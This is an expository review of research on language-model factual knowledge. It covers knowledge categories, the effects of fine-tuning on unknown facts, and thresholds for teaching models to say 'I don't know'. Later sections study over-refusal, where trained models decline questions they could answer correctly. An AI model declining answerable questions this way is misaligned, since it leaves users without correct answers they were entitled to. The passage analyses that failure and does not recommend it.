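| Gemini-2.5-Flash, EntityQuestions | 45.7% | about 57% | about 25% |

(The last two figures with reasoning come from slightly fewer than 1,000 questions.) Reasoning adds few percentage points for Gemma-4-12B, largely because its level without reasoning is so low on these obscure facts.

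Reasoning helps even with questions that need no calculation, partly because it gives the model extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. On SimpleQA Verified, however, performance declined once the filler went beyond 2,048 tokens.

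The content of the reasoning helps too. The team extracted the facts the model mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k. In one case, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal until it had a list of the earlier kings.

Reasoning can also lead the model to a wrong answer. When all the facts in its reasoning were correct, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave the right final answer 41.4% of the time on SimpleQA Verified and 71.1% on EntityQuestions. When at least one was false, the figures fell to 26.4% and 32.2%. Harder questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the team compared different attempts at the same question. A model that recalls useful facts on one attempt and invents some on the next may therefore alternate between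 right and wrong answers, which puts the fact being tested in the middle category.

Calderon and colleagues found that, overall, models trained to reason become more consistent when they reason, unlike the Gemma3 models. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and concludes that they do not produce their best reasoning for recall by default. A label from a test without that instruction may therefore understate what a reasoning model can recall.

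## What fine-tuning on facts from each category does

The main evidence on how well facts from each category work as training examples comes from an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, who devised SliCK for it. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on one category at a time and found that MaybeKnown facts made the best training examples, better than facts the model already got right every time.

### One category at a time

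Gekhman and colleagues built four training sets of 6,142 questions, each from a single category, and a fifth set of the same size with the natural mix of all four categories. The scarcest category in each relation limited how many questions about that relation each single-category set could contain. For example, only 206 facts about record labels were HighlyKnown, so each of these sets contained 206 questions about record labels. The four sets had the same mix of relations, so the main difference between them was how well the model knew the answers beforehand.

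The team updated all the model's parameters for 50 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set), and by the end the model answered every training question correctly. They also recorded its accuracy at early stopping, the epoch at which it did best on a separate set of questions, usually after five to ten epochs. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so a fine-tuned model had to rely on what it had stored before fine-tuning or guess.

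The table gives accuracy in percent at early stopping and, after the arrow, at 50 epochs.

| Training examples | All test facts | HighlyKnown test facts | MaybeKnown test facts | WeaklyKnown test facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 |
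| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 |

At early stopping, accuracy was 3.1 percentage points higher after training on MaybeKnown facts than after training on HighlyKnown facts. About four fifths of this gain came from the MaybeKnown test facts, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test facts was almost the same for both training sets.

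The experiment does not show why MaybeKnown examples work better. One possible explanation is that the model already answers HighlyKnown questions reliably, so training on them changes little. Training on facts that the model has stored but does not always produce may make it more likely to produce stored answers in general, including answers to MaybeKnown questions it did not see in training.

With early stopping, though, there was no need to sort the data. The natural mix, about a quarter of which is MaybeKnown, scored 43.5% and the purely MaybeKnown set scored 43.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The MaybeKnown set did clearly better only after 50 epochs, when the natural mix had dropped to 41.8%.

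The result applies to SliCK's MaybeKnown category as a whole. The figures don't show whether a fact the model gets right with one prompt in ten is as useful for fine-tuning as one it gets right with nine in ten. Another team might count the first fact as unknown and the second as known, so it could not assume that fine-tuning on its own middle category would have the same benefit. The experiment also used only one model.

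### Why unknown facts do their damage late

Training on Unknown facts did little harm at first. At early stopping, the model still answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly. After 50 epochs it answered only 55.8% correctly, missing many that it had previously got right with all ten prompts.

Gekhman and colleagues traced the delay to how slowly the model learned the Unknown examples. In a second set of experiments, they combined the three known categories and varied the share of Unknown facts in the training data. At early stopping, the model had learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference at that point, but it made a large difference after 50 epochs, which grew with the share of Unknown facts. Long training did little harm when the data contained only Known facts, so the number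 of epochs alone can't explain the damage.

To estimate the size of the effect, the team recorded after every epoch how many examples of each kind the model had learned, and fitted a linear formula to the test accuracy in percent:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (K/N) − 8.3 · (U/N).

Here N is the number of training examples, K the number of Known examples the model answers correctly, and U the number of Unknown examples it answers correctly. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. Learning a Known example raises accuracy by about as much as learning an Unknown one lowers it.

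If half the examples are Unknown, the formula predicts that learning all of them lowers accuracy by 8.3/2, or about 4 points. In the experiment with this mix, accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs, which is close to the prediction. The formula predicts the accuracy itself less accurately. It gives 40.6% for a model that has learned all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones, and 36.4% for a model that has learned all the examples. Both are more than 2 points below the measured values.

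Fine-tuning on unknown facts also lowers accuracy on other kinds of question. On the seven relations absent from the training data, the coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0. Learning unknown facts about where places are can therefore make a model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learns a general tendency to give answers that its stored knowledge does not support. When they replaced the answers to Unknown examples with "I don't know", the late fall in accuracy on the questions the model answered did not occur.

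### Where to put the weakly known facts

The formula counts WeaklyKnown facts as Known, but a three-way split based on greedy answers would count them as Unknown. Their effect in training was between those of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. After 50 epochs on WeaklyKnown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions was 21.5 points lower than at early stopping. The drop was 39.8 points for training on Unknown facts and 0.3 points for training on HighlyKnown ones.

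A team that filters out only SliCK's Unknown facts therefore keeps the WeaklyKnown facts, which can do about half as much damage as Unknown ones in a long training run. A stricter filter would also remove the WeaklyKnown facts, but they may have some value in a mixture. At early stopping, the natural mix gave the highest accuracy on WeaklyKnown test questions, 14.1%.

Moving the boundary would also change the reported effect of each category. If WeaklyKnown and Unknown were merged, a third of the facts in the merged category would be WeaklyKnown. A simple weighted average of the two results gives an accuracy of about 29% after 50 epochs, compared with 25.8% for Unknown facts alone, so unknown facts would look less harmful.

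If WeaklyKnown facts instead joined the MaybeKnown ones, they would make up 40% of the merged category. Its weighted average accuracy would be 41.8% at early stopping and 40.1% after 50 epochs. The advantage over HighlyKnown examples would shrink from 3.1 points to 1.3 at early stopping, and would disappear after 50 epochs. A study with this broader middle category might not have found that maybe-known examples are the most useful.

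These averages are probably too low, because training on a mixture can give a higher score than the weighted average of its categories. The natural mix scored 43.5% at early stopping, while the weighted average of its four categories is about 40%. A merged category might therefore keep more of the advantage than the averages suggest, but measuring how much would require a training run on the merged set.

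### Category shifts after LoRA training

Pletenev and colleagues trained on Unknown facts deliberately and looked for changes in everything else. LoRA, the method they used, adds the product of two small tables of new parameters to each original table W₀:

W = W₀ + BA.

The team used the smallest possible version, in which B has one column and A has one row. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters, training then adjusts 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

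The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for ten epochs on between 1 and 3,000 Unknown facts. In some runs they also added one or ten HighlyKnown facts, or one or ten paraphrases, for each Unknown fact. They then repeated the ten-prompt test on all 21,036 facts, including those used in training. Each pair in the table gives the positive shift, as a share of facts, followed by the negative shift.

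| Unknown facts in training | Nothing added | One known fact for each | Ten known facts for each | Ten paraphrases for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 / 0.053 | 0.036 / 0.054 | 0.056 / 0.118 | 0.045 / 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.021 / 0.245 | 0.051 / 0.181 | 0.068 / 0.158 | 0.038 / 0.187 |
| 100 | 0.067 / 0.172 | 0.083 / 0.151 | 0.071 / 0.181 | 0.064 / 0.204 |
| 500 | 0.096 / 0.195 | 0.100 / 0.191 | 0.089 / 0.213 | 0.076 / 0.250 |
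| 3,000 | 0.222 / 0.235 | 0.229 / 0.202 | 0.163 / 0.149 | 0.213 / 0.253 |

More facts got worse than got better in nearly every run. The two exceptions in the table both mix 3,000 new facts with known ones, and there the new facts inflate the positive shift because they also make up 14% of the test. In the run with one known fact added for each new one, the model learned 92% of the new facts. If the shifts are shares of all 21,036 facts, as they appear to be, this accounts for about 0.13 of the positive shift of 0.229. That leaves about 0.10 for facts outside the training set, half the negative shift of 0.202.

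Pletenev and colleagues recommend mixing HighlyKnown facts in with the new ones. Adding one HighlyKnown fact for each new fact reduced the negative shift in every run with ten or more new facts, though only from 0.195 to 0.191 in the run with 500. Adding ten for each new fact gave mixed results. With a single new fact, it more than doubled the negative shift, from 0.053 to 0.118. With 3,000 new facts, it produced the smallest negative shift for that number, but the model learned only 48% of them, compared with 98% when nothing was added, which may be why the shift was smaller.

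All the added facts were HighlyKnown, so these runs do not test whether MaybeKnown facts would have protected the model better. Gekhman and colleagues' results make this a natural comparison to run next.

Many of the changes involved facts similar to those in the training set. In the run with 500 new facts and one known fact for each, 802 facts fell from HighlyKnown to Unknown. For 81% of them, the relation linked the same kinds of things as a relation in the training data, such as a populated place and its region.

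### How much one new fact really changes

Training on a single fact gave a positive shift of 0.034 and a negative shift of 0.053. As shares of all the facts in the test, these are about 700 facts that moved to a better-known category and 1,100 that moved to a less-known one. But only four facts moved from Unknown to HighlyKnown, and five moved the other way. Almost all the others must have moved into or out of MaybeKnown, and a single changed answer can be enough to cause that.

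Fewer refusals could explain much of the positive shift. The original model declined to answer 3,189 questions, while the model trained on one fact declined 758. If about three in ten of the roughly 2,400 newly answered questions moved up a category, that would explain the whole positive shift. Fewer refusals cannot explain the negative shift, because a refusal already counts as a wrong answer.

Relabelling noise could contribute to both shifts, depending on how the test was run. If the model decoded greedily and the prompts were the same before and after training, retesting the untrained model should give practically the same labels, so there would be almost no noise to subtract. If the answers were sampled, or if the team drew new example questions for the second test, some labels would change even without training.

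Suppose the ten answers are independent and that, across the facts the model sometimes gets right, its true rate of correct answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 23% of all facts must then be of this kind to match the 19% labelled MaybeKnown. By this rough calculation, about 2% of all facts would move up in a repeat test and another 2% would move down. Noise of this size would explain more than half the positive shift and over a third of the negative one.

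However, noise should move about as many facts up as down, because two tests of the same model should give equally good results on average. The negative shift exceeds the positive one by 0.019, or about 400 facts, even though fewer refusals push facts up. Some real loss is therefore likely, unless the second test's prompts happened to be harder for many facts at once. Repeating the test on the untrained model, as was done with Gemma-4-12B, would show how much noise to subtract from each shift.

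Even without noise, a changed label may reflect only a slight change in the model, because a small shift in probability can change the greedy answer. To measure this effect, a team could train the model on one fact it already knows and count how many facts change category.

The results for a second model make it even less likely that the shifts measure knowledge alone. When Pletenev and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on one unknown fact and one paraphrase, the positive shift was 0.159 and the negative shift was 0.106. One new fact is very unlikely to have taught the model so many others. The training more plausibly changed how the model answers questions, such as how often it declines or how it words its replies.

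### Known facts at the end of training

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind the damage. To avoid having to sort real facts into known and unknown, they invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on many rewordings of 2,000 of the biographies and withheld the other 1,000. The main experiments needed no threshold because the facts in the first group were known by construction and the withheld ones were unknown.

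The team then fine-tuned the model on questions about known people and compared the result with versions trained on data in which all the facts of one kind were unknown. With unknown birth years in the training data, accuracy on questions about the birth years of other, known people fell from 54.9% to 25.2%, while accuracy on death years fell only from 65.0% to 61.8%. The other three versions showed the same pattern, losing half or slightly more of their accuracy on the kind of fact that was unknown in training.

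A small number of unknown facts reduced accuracy much more when the training data contained no known facts of the same kind. When the data included known birth years, for example, accuracy fell slowly at first and dropped sharply only once most of the birth years were unknown. When the team removed the known ones, accuracy fell steeply from the start. The effect therefore depends both on the overall share of unknown facts, which Gekhman and colleagues had varied, and on whether each kind of question comes with some examples that the model can answer from memory.

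Dang and colleagues link the damage to attention, the part of the model that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. After training on unknown facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name when answering and relied more on the surrounding words of the question. Training on known facts had the opposite effect. When the team added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values, accuracy on the affected kind of fact fell much less, which suggests the change in attention is part of the cause.

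This led to a remedy called KnownPatch, which puts a small number of known examples at the end of training. In one test, the first 80% of the training data consisted of unknown facts and the last 20% of known ones. Accuracy on questions about the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and was higher than with the same examples shuffled. Even with known facts making up only the final 5%, accuracy was higher than with shuffling. Accuracy also improved on questions about a kind of fact missing from the final portion, so the remedy does more than reinforce the particular facts in that portion.

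In these experiments, a fact counts as "known" if the model has seen it in training, even if the model can't recall it reliably. The model trained only on known facts answered between 44% and 65% of the test questions correctly, depending on the kind of fact. A test that asks each question repeatedly might classify many of the "known" facts as maybe known or even unknown. The invented people in the test set had appeared in 5 to 50 rewordings each, so the model had probably learned some much better than others.

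To check this on real facts, Dang and colleagues used SliCK's four categories. They chose four relations with many HighlyKnown and Unknown facts for training, and again found a large drop, averaging 37%, for the kind of fact that was unknown. A separate test set combined HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown facts. In another experiment, they used five prompts and counted a fact as known if at least one answer was correct. Damage can go unnoticed under this lenient rule, because a fact that drops from five correct answers to one still counts as known. None of these experiments compared MaybeKnown with HighlyKnown facts as training examples.

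Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, propose a remedy that does not require sorting the facts. They first teach the model the facts in the training data with one LoRA, then freeze that LoRA and train a second one on the task. Because the model has already learned the facts, the second stage is less likely to teach it to make up answers. They remove the first LoRA before using the model.

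### Removing what the model cannot recall

All these experiments except Liu and colleagues' used questions with short answers, but people usually fine-tune chatbots on longer replies that contain many facts. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, applied the idea to 3,468 conversations from OpenAssistant, a public set of chat data. Their method, Recall Rewrite, splits each reply into claims, tests whether the model can recall each one, and rewrites the reply without the claims the model cannot recall. The team calls such methods knowledge-aligned fine-tuning.

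A second language model writes five questions about each claim, and the model under test answers each question twice at temperature 0.5. A judge decides whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions receive a supporting answer and no more than two receive a contradicting one. By this rule, 79% of the claims that required factual knowledge counted as known for Qwen3-4B-Base, an Alibaba model.

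This rule doesn't correspond to a single correctness rate. Two supporting answers out of ten can be enough if most of the others are irrelevant rather than contradictory, but seven can be too few. For example, seven answers supported the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596, but the other three, each to a different question, named another city. The method therefore removed the claim, although nine of the ten answers gave the correct year. Both the known and unknown groups contain claims that most other schemes would call maybe known.

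The team trained the model on the original and the rewritten replies, then asked it to write about 500 people and, in a second test, 500 other subjects such as places and companies. With the rewritten replies, the share of its claims that a fact-checking program could support rose from 36.0% to 56.2% for people and from 76.6% to 84.2% for other subjects. But the model declined to write about 252 of the people, up from 4, and the number of supported claims about people fell by half.

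Another experiment varied the share of known claims in the training data but kept the prompts, the number of replies and the number of refusals the same.

| Known claims in training | Supported claims about people | People declined | Supported claims about other subjects | Other subjects declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% (2,679) | 214 | 84.7% (5,418) | 97 |
| 50% | 39.5% (4,268) | 13 | 78.7% (5,806) | 45 |
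| 0% | 39.1% (3,680) | 4 | 79.0% (4,458) | 22 |

Almost all of the improvement came as the share of known claims rose from 50% to 100%. Fine-tuning on replies in which half the claims were unknown gave no better accuracy than fine-tuning on replies in which all of them were unknown. In the SliCK experiment, by contrast, the damage grew in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model had learned. The two results are not directly comparable, because a model that writes long replies can mention some facts and omit others, or give no reply.

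More refusals also explain why training on the fully known set yielded fewer supported claims than training on the half-known set. The model wrote far fewer biographies after training on the fully known set, but those it wrote averaged 9.4 supported claims, compared with 8.8 after training on the half-known set.

### What a stricter filter removes

Becker and colleagues also trained the model with five versions of the threshold, each time with 100 refusals in the training data. These runs come closer to testing the value of maybe-known claims. The last two columns show the percentage of claims that were supported, with the number of supported claims in brackets.

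| Rule for keeping a claim | Claims kept | People | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from 2 questions, any number of contradictions | 84.7% | 43.2% (3,870) | 80.5% (6,877) |
| Support from 1 question, at most 2 questions with contradictions | 83.2% | 43.0% (3,854) | 80.9% (6,603) |
| Support from 2 questions, at most 2 with contradictions | 79.4% | 43.9% (2,989) | 82.8% (6,006) |
| Support from 2 questions, none with contradictions | 62.3% | 49.3% (2,802) | 84.3% (5,312) |
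| Both answers supporting for 3 questions, at most 2 with contradictions | 53.6% | 49.8% (3,198) | 82.3% (5,206) |

About 31% of the claims pass the first rule but fail the last and strictest one, because the model recalls them only some of the time or not clearly enough. Leaving them out raised the share of supported claims about people from 43.2% to 49.8%, but reduced their number by about a sixth. For other subjects, the share rose by less than 2 percentage points and the number fell by almost a quarter.

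Maybe-known claims thus seem to make the model say more, including more that is true, but also make more errors. This is compatible with the SliCK result because the measures differ. Gekhman and colleagues mainly measured the share of all test questions answered correctly, which a model can raise by attempting answers it is unsure of, whereas it can raise the share of supported claims by leaving uncertain claims out. A team that wants the model to answer as many questions as possible therefore has more reason to keep maybe-known facts than one that wants to avoid errors.

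The comparison is still indirect because the rules also changed the length of the training replies, and the team never trained a model on maybe-known claims alone. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their split into known and unknown leaves out partial knowledge.

### Weights instead of categories

Another option is to keep every example and vary how much the model learns from it. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), the correctness rate itself sets the strength of the training signal. The team asked Llama 3.2-3B each training question five times at temperature 0.7, with different solved examples each time, and used another model to grade the answers. An example with correctness rate s then received the weight

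w = (5s + 1) / 6.

A fact has a weight of 1/6 if the model gets none of its five answers right, and the weight rises by 1/6 with each correct answer, up to 1. In the three datasets, which covered general knowledge, medicine and science, between 31% and 45% of the questions had one to four correct answers.

Measurement errors matter less with weights than with a filter. If one of the five answers comes out differently by chance, the weight changes by 1/6, whereas a filter might remove the example. But the method still has one sharp threshold, because it adds a special token meaning "I don't know" to the training answer only when all five answers are wrong. A fact whose true chance of being answered correctly is 0.1 would receive this token 59% of the time.

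To separate the effect of the weights from that of the token, the team also trained the models with the weights but without the token. Llama's average accuracy over the three datasets was 39.2%, compared with 38.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, and Qwen2.5-3B's was 41.2%, compared with 39.8%. These gains are small, and Llama's accuracy on the general-knowledge questions fell slightly, from 31.0% to 30.5%.

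Filtering the training data to examples Llama was judged to know already gave an average accuracy of 36.9%, lower than either weighting or ordinary fine-tuning. The discarded examples seem to contain something useful, which fits the strong performance of SliCK's natural mix at early stopping.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* compares three schemes for weighting training examples, in which the weight rises with the correctness rate, falls with it or stays the same. The comparison does not show whether maybe-known examples are the useful ones, because the team did not train separately on examples with middle scores. The rising scheme gives the most weight to facts the model always gets right, but in the SliCK experiment those facts were less useful than MaybeKnown ones. A fourth scheme that gives the most weight to the middle of the scale would test that result directly.

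## Choosing the threshold when a model is taught to say "I don't know"

When people train a model to decline questions it cannot answer, they must label each training question with either an answer or a refusal. For a fact that the model gets right six times in ten, the label depends on the threshold. Fine-tuning on true answers doesn't require this choice, because the question can keep its answer. A low threshold teaches the model to answer questions that it often gets wrong, and a high one teaches it to decline questions that it usually gets right.

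### Training at different thresholds

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the same model, Llama-2-7b-chat (a Meta chat model with 7 billion parameters), with several thresholds. They sampled ten answers from it at temperature 1 for each of the 87,622 training questions in TriviaQA, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the gold answer. A question counted as known if its share of correct answers reached the "Ik threshold" (for "I know"). The default threshold was 1.0, so one wrong answer in ten made a question unknown.

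The team trained the model to answer each known question with one of its own correct answers, and every unknown question with the same refusal, which began "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". They held back a tenth of these questions to choose between versions of the model, and tested on 11,313 others. At the default threshold, 45.05% of the test questions were known and the rest were unknown.

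Their main score, the truthful rate, is the share of questions the model answers correctly plus the share it declines that are labeled "unknown". Refusals on known questions and wrong answers both count as failures. The table gives percentages of all test questions.

| Method | Answered correctly | Declined and unknown | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 |
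| Fine-tuning on the labelled questions | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 |
| Best of ten | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of replies in which one is preferred to the other. In "best of ten", the fine-tuned model writes ten replies and a second model, trained on pairs of this kind, picks one. Plain fine-tuning made the model too cautious. It declined 84% of the unknown questions but also 43% of the known ones.

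The labels had to come from the model being trained. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on labels made for two other models, Mistral and Baichuan, its truthful rate fell to 69.0% and 61.9%. Both sets of labels contained many more refusals, and with the Baichuan labels Llama answered only 8.9% of the test questions correctly.

The team then repeated the fine-tuning at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. As the threshold rose, the model answered fewer questions correctly but declined more of the unknown ones. The increase in correct refusals was larger than the drop in correct answers, so the truthful rate kept rising. They concluded that raising the threshold makes an assistant more truthful but less helpful.

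Under DPO, the best truthful rate was 74.28% at a threshold of 0.5 and 77.89% at 1.0. But this order depended on adding a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning. Without it, the model trained at 1.0 sometimes garbled the refusal sentence that the scoring program looked for, and its truthful rate was only 66.14%.

### When the marking changes with the threshold

The truthful rate depends on both the labels of the test questions and the model's replies. Cheng and colleagues do not say whether they relabelled the test questions for each threshold, but they very probably did. They describe each threshold as producing its own dataset, and the name of the test file on the study's public code page, OpenMOSS's *Say I Dont Know*, includes the threshold 1.0.

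If so, a stricter threshold also makes more refusals count as right. Suppose a trained model declines a question that the original model got right in seven of ten attempts. With test labels at 0.5 the refusal is a failure, and with labels at 1.0 it is a success, though the model has done the same thing. In general,

truthful rate = C + D(t),

where C is the share of questions that the model answers correctly and D(t) is the share that it declines and that have a correctness rate below the threshold t. C does not depend on t, and D(t) can only grow as t rises. The truthful rate of an unchanged model therefore never falls when the tester raises the threshold, and it usually goes up.

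This alone could explain the gap between the two DPO runs. At a threshold of 1.0, refusals on unknown questions made up 38.59% of the test. If one in ten of those refusals were on questions the model had answered correctly five to nine times out of ten, scoring them with the 0.5 labels would remove the whole advantage.

A model that declined every question would have a truthful rate of 1 − K(t), the share of facts below the threshold. That rate is hard to beat on hard questions. Cheng and colleagues also tested their models on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, where 75.35% of the questions were unknown at a threshold of 1.0. None of their methods had a truthful rate above 72.30%, so a model that always said "I don't know" would have done better than all of them. On TriviaQA, it would have scored 54.95%, well below every method.

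Strict labels also hide the loss of some correct answers. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original Llama-2-7b-chat answered 54.0% of the same TriviaQA questions correctly, although only 45.05% had counted as known. Even if the model got every known question right, it must also have answered at least about 16% of the unknown ones correctly. When a trained model declines a question that the original would have answered correctly, the user loses a correct answer, but the refusal counts as a success in the truthful rate.

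A higher threshold probably reduces the number of wrong answers, since the model attempts fewer questions. But the rising truthful rate is not good evidence that the model has become better at identifying which questions it can answer. To test that, a team would have to score all the trained models against one fixed set of labels, or use a metric that needs no labels.

### A threshold from the cost of errors

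Such a score follows from deciding how bad a wrong answer is. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong one lose c points and a refusal score 0. If the model is right with probability p, answering is worth on average

p − c(1 − p),

which is more than zero when

p > c / (1 + c).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good (c = 1), the model should answer whenever it is right more than half the time. For c = 3 the threshold is 0.75, and for c = 9 it is 0.9. Cheng and colleagues' lowest threshold, 0.1, would suit a user for whom a wrong answer does a ninth as much harm as a correct one does good. No finite value of c gives their default threshold of 1.0.

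If declining to answer is worth d points instead of zero, the threshold becomes (c + d)/(1 + c). The value of d is negative for a user who finds refusals annoying. With c = 1, changing d from 0 to −0.2 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4.

Kalai and colleagues propose building this rule into the tests. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only above a stated level of confidence, called the confidence target, and with the matching penalty for errors. They suggest targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (They print a penalty of 2 beside 0.75, but the formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 would match a target of two thirds.) Most earlier tests with penalties left them out of the instructions, which Kalai and colleagues compare to marking students down by an undisclosed amount. They also want the targets added to benchmarks that developers already use, not only to special tests for hallucination.

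The cost rule shows how much a misplaced label matters. Putting a fact with true rate p on the wrong side of the threshold t loses

(1 + c) · |p − t|

points per question. With c = 3, declining a fact that the model gets right 80% of the time loses 0.2 points, whereas answering one that it never gets right loses 3. Labels close to the threshold are the least stable when a tester repeats the test, but they are also the cheapest to get wrong.

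The same rule can be used to compare Cheng and colleagues' models without test labels. The table uses Zhu and colleagues' figures for the original model and the rates of correct and wrong answers for two of the trained models. Scores are in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 3 | Score, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, answers everything | 54.0 | 46.0 | 8.0 | −84.0 | −360.0 |
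| Fine-tuned at threshold 1.0 | 28.6 | 6.0 | 22.6 | 10.6 | −25.4 |
| Best of ten at threshold 1.0 | 38.4 | 9.5 | 28.9 | 9.8 | −47.2 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best-of-ten method is clearly ahead at c = 1, and plain fine-tuning is very slightly ahead at c = 3. At c = 9, never answering would be better than either method, because only 83% of the fine-tuned model's answers were correct and the break-even point is 90%. Some of the answers marked wrong may be right, since substring matching agrees with human graders on only about 90% of TriviaQA answers.

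A strict threshold in the training labels therefore does not guarantee an equally strict model. The training data gave answers only to questions that had been answered correctly ten times out of ten, but the model still attempted many test questions that it got wrong. The strict threshold also removed good answers from the training data. A question with a true rate of 0.95 is worth answering even at c = 9, but it fails the ten-out-of-ten test 40% of the time and is then labelled as a question to decline.

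### Declining only what the model never gets right

Gekhman and colleagues tried the opposite extreme in their SliCK experiment, where a fact was Unknown only if all 170 answers were wrong. They took the training set in which half the examples were Unknown, replaced the answers to the Unknown examples with "I don't know", and fine-tuned the original model again. At early stopping, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, and it answered 58.7% of the test questions.

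Correct answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3% of all questions, and wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4%. The model lost about one correct answer for every five errors it avoided. Relabelling is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the credit for a correct one.

This is a good trade-off, but nearly two in five of the remaining answers were wrong. The lenient threshold is a likely cause, because the model was still taught to answer questions about MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts, including facts it had got right once in 170 attempts. If the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 points, a model that declined every question would score higher, so a user with c = 3 would need a stricter threshold.

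### Why trained models decline too much

Over-refusal means declining questions that the model could have answered correctly, as Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuned model did. Zhu and colleagues say its accuracy fell from 45.05% to 28.57%, but 45.05% is the share of test questions labelled known. The original model's accuracy was 54.0%, so the loss was larger.

Zhu and colleagues trace over-refusal to two kinds of conflict in the training data. The first arises when very similar questions carry opposite labels. A model that learns to decline the unknown question will then tend to decline the known one too. The team matched each unknown question with the most similar known one, comparing the long lists of numbers that the model uses to represent them internally. The similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two lists) often passed a high cut-off such as 0.97.

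Any single threshold will produce such pairs, because a small difference in correctness rate is enough to put two similar questions on opposite sides of it. To reduce these conflicts, the team added a second measurement, certainty. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity in meaning among ten sampled answers, whether or not they are correct.

The other conflict arises because fine-tuning can make a model better at questions it used to miss, while it is still trained to decline them. The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct briefly on questions it already answered well, then measured its correctness again. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, correctness rose for 69% of the questions where it had started below 0.5.

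That figure probably overstates the problem. On multiple-choice questions, correctness was the probability the model gave to the right option, so even the slightest increase counted as a rise. On TriviaQA, correctness was the share of ten sampled answers that were right. There the figure was only 12% after training on 1,000 questions and 23% after 8,000, and some of those rises must be sampling noise.

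Their method, CRaFT, selects training examples in four steps:

1. Measure the correctness and certainty of the model's answers to every question.
2. Train the model briefly on questions with high values of both, and measure again.
3. Divide the questions at a correctness threshold, and discard those below it whose correctness rose in step 2.
4. Keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest, and replace the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know".

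(The algorithm as printed also discards questions below the threshold whose correctness stayed the same. Taken literally, this would remove every question that the model had never got right, so the version in the paper's diagram, which discards only those that rose, is more plausible.)

Maybe-known facts near the threshold usually have varied answers and low certainty. CRaFT therefore tends to drop those just above the threshold from the training data and keep those just below it as examples of what to decline. Among facts below the threshold, it first removes those on which the model always repeats the same wrong answer, because their certainty is high, so the model may get little practice in declining such questions.

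The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b-chat on TriviaQA, in percent of test questions. Each training set had four refusals for every answer.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.0 | 46.0 | 0 |
| Labels from correctness only | 41.3 | 18.3 | 40.4 |
| Correctness and certainty | 45.2 | 20.5 | 34.3 |
| CRaFT | 38.5 | 12.9 | 48.6 |

Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT to reduce over-refusal, but here it declined more questions than the simpler method, which bases labels on correctness alone. Correct answers fell by 2.8 points and wrong answers by 5.4 points, so CRaFT is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a correct one. The version that used certainty without the second measurement did reduce refusals.

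The team ranked the methods by a score of their own, the Truthful Helpfulness Score, which they define through the areas of triangles. For an original model that answers everything with accuracy a, the definition simplifies to

correct − wrong · a / (1 − a).

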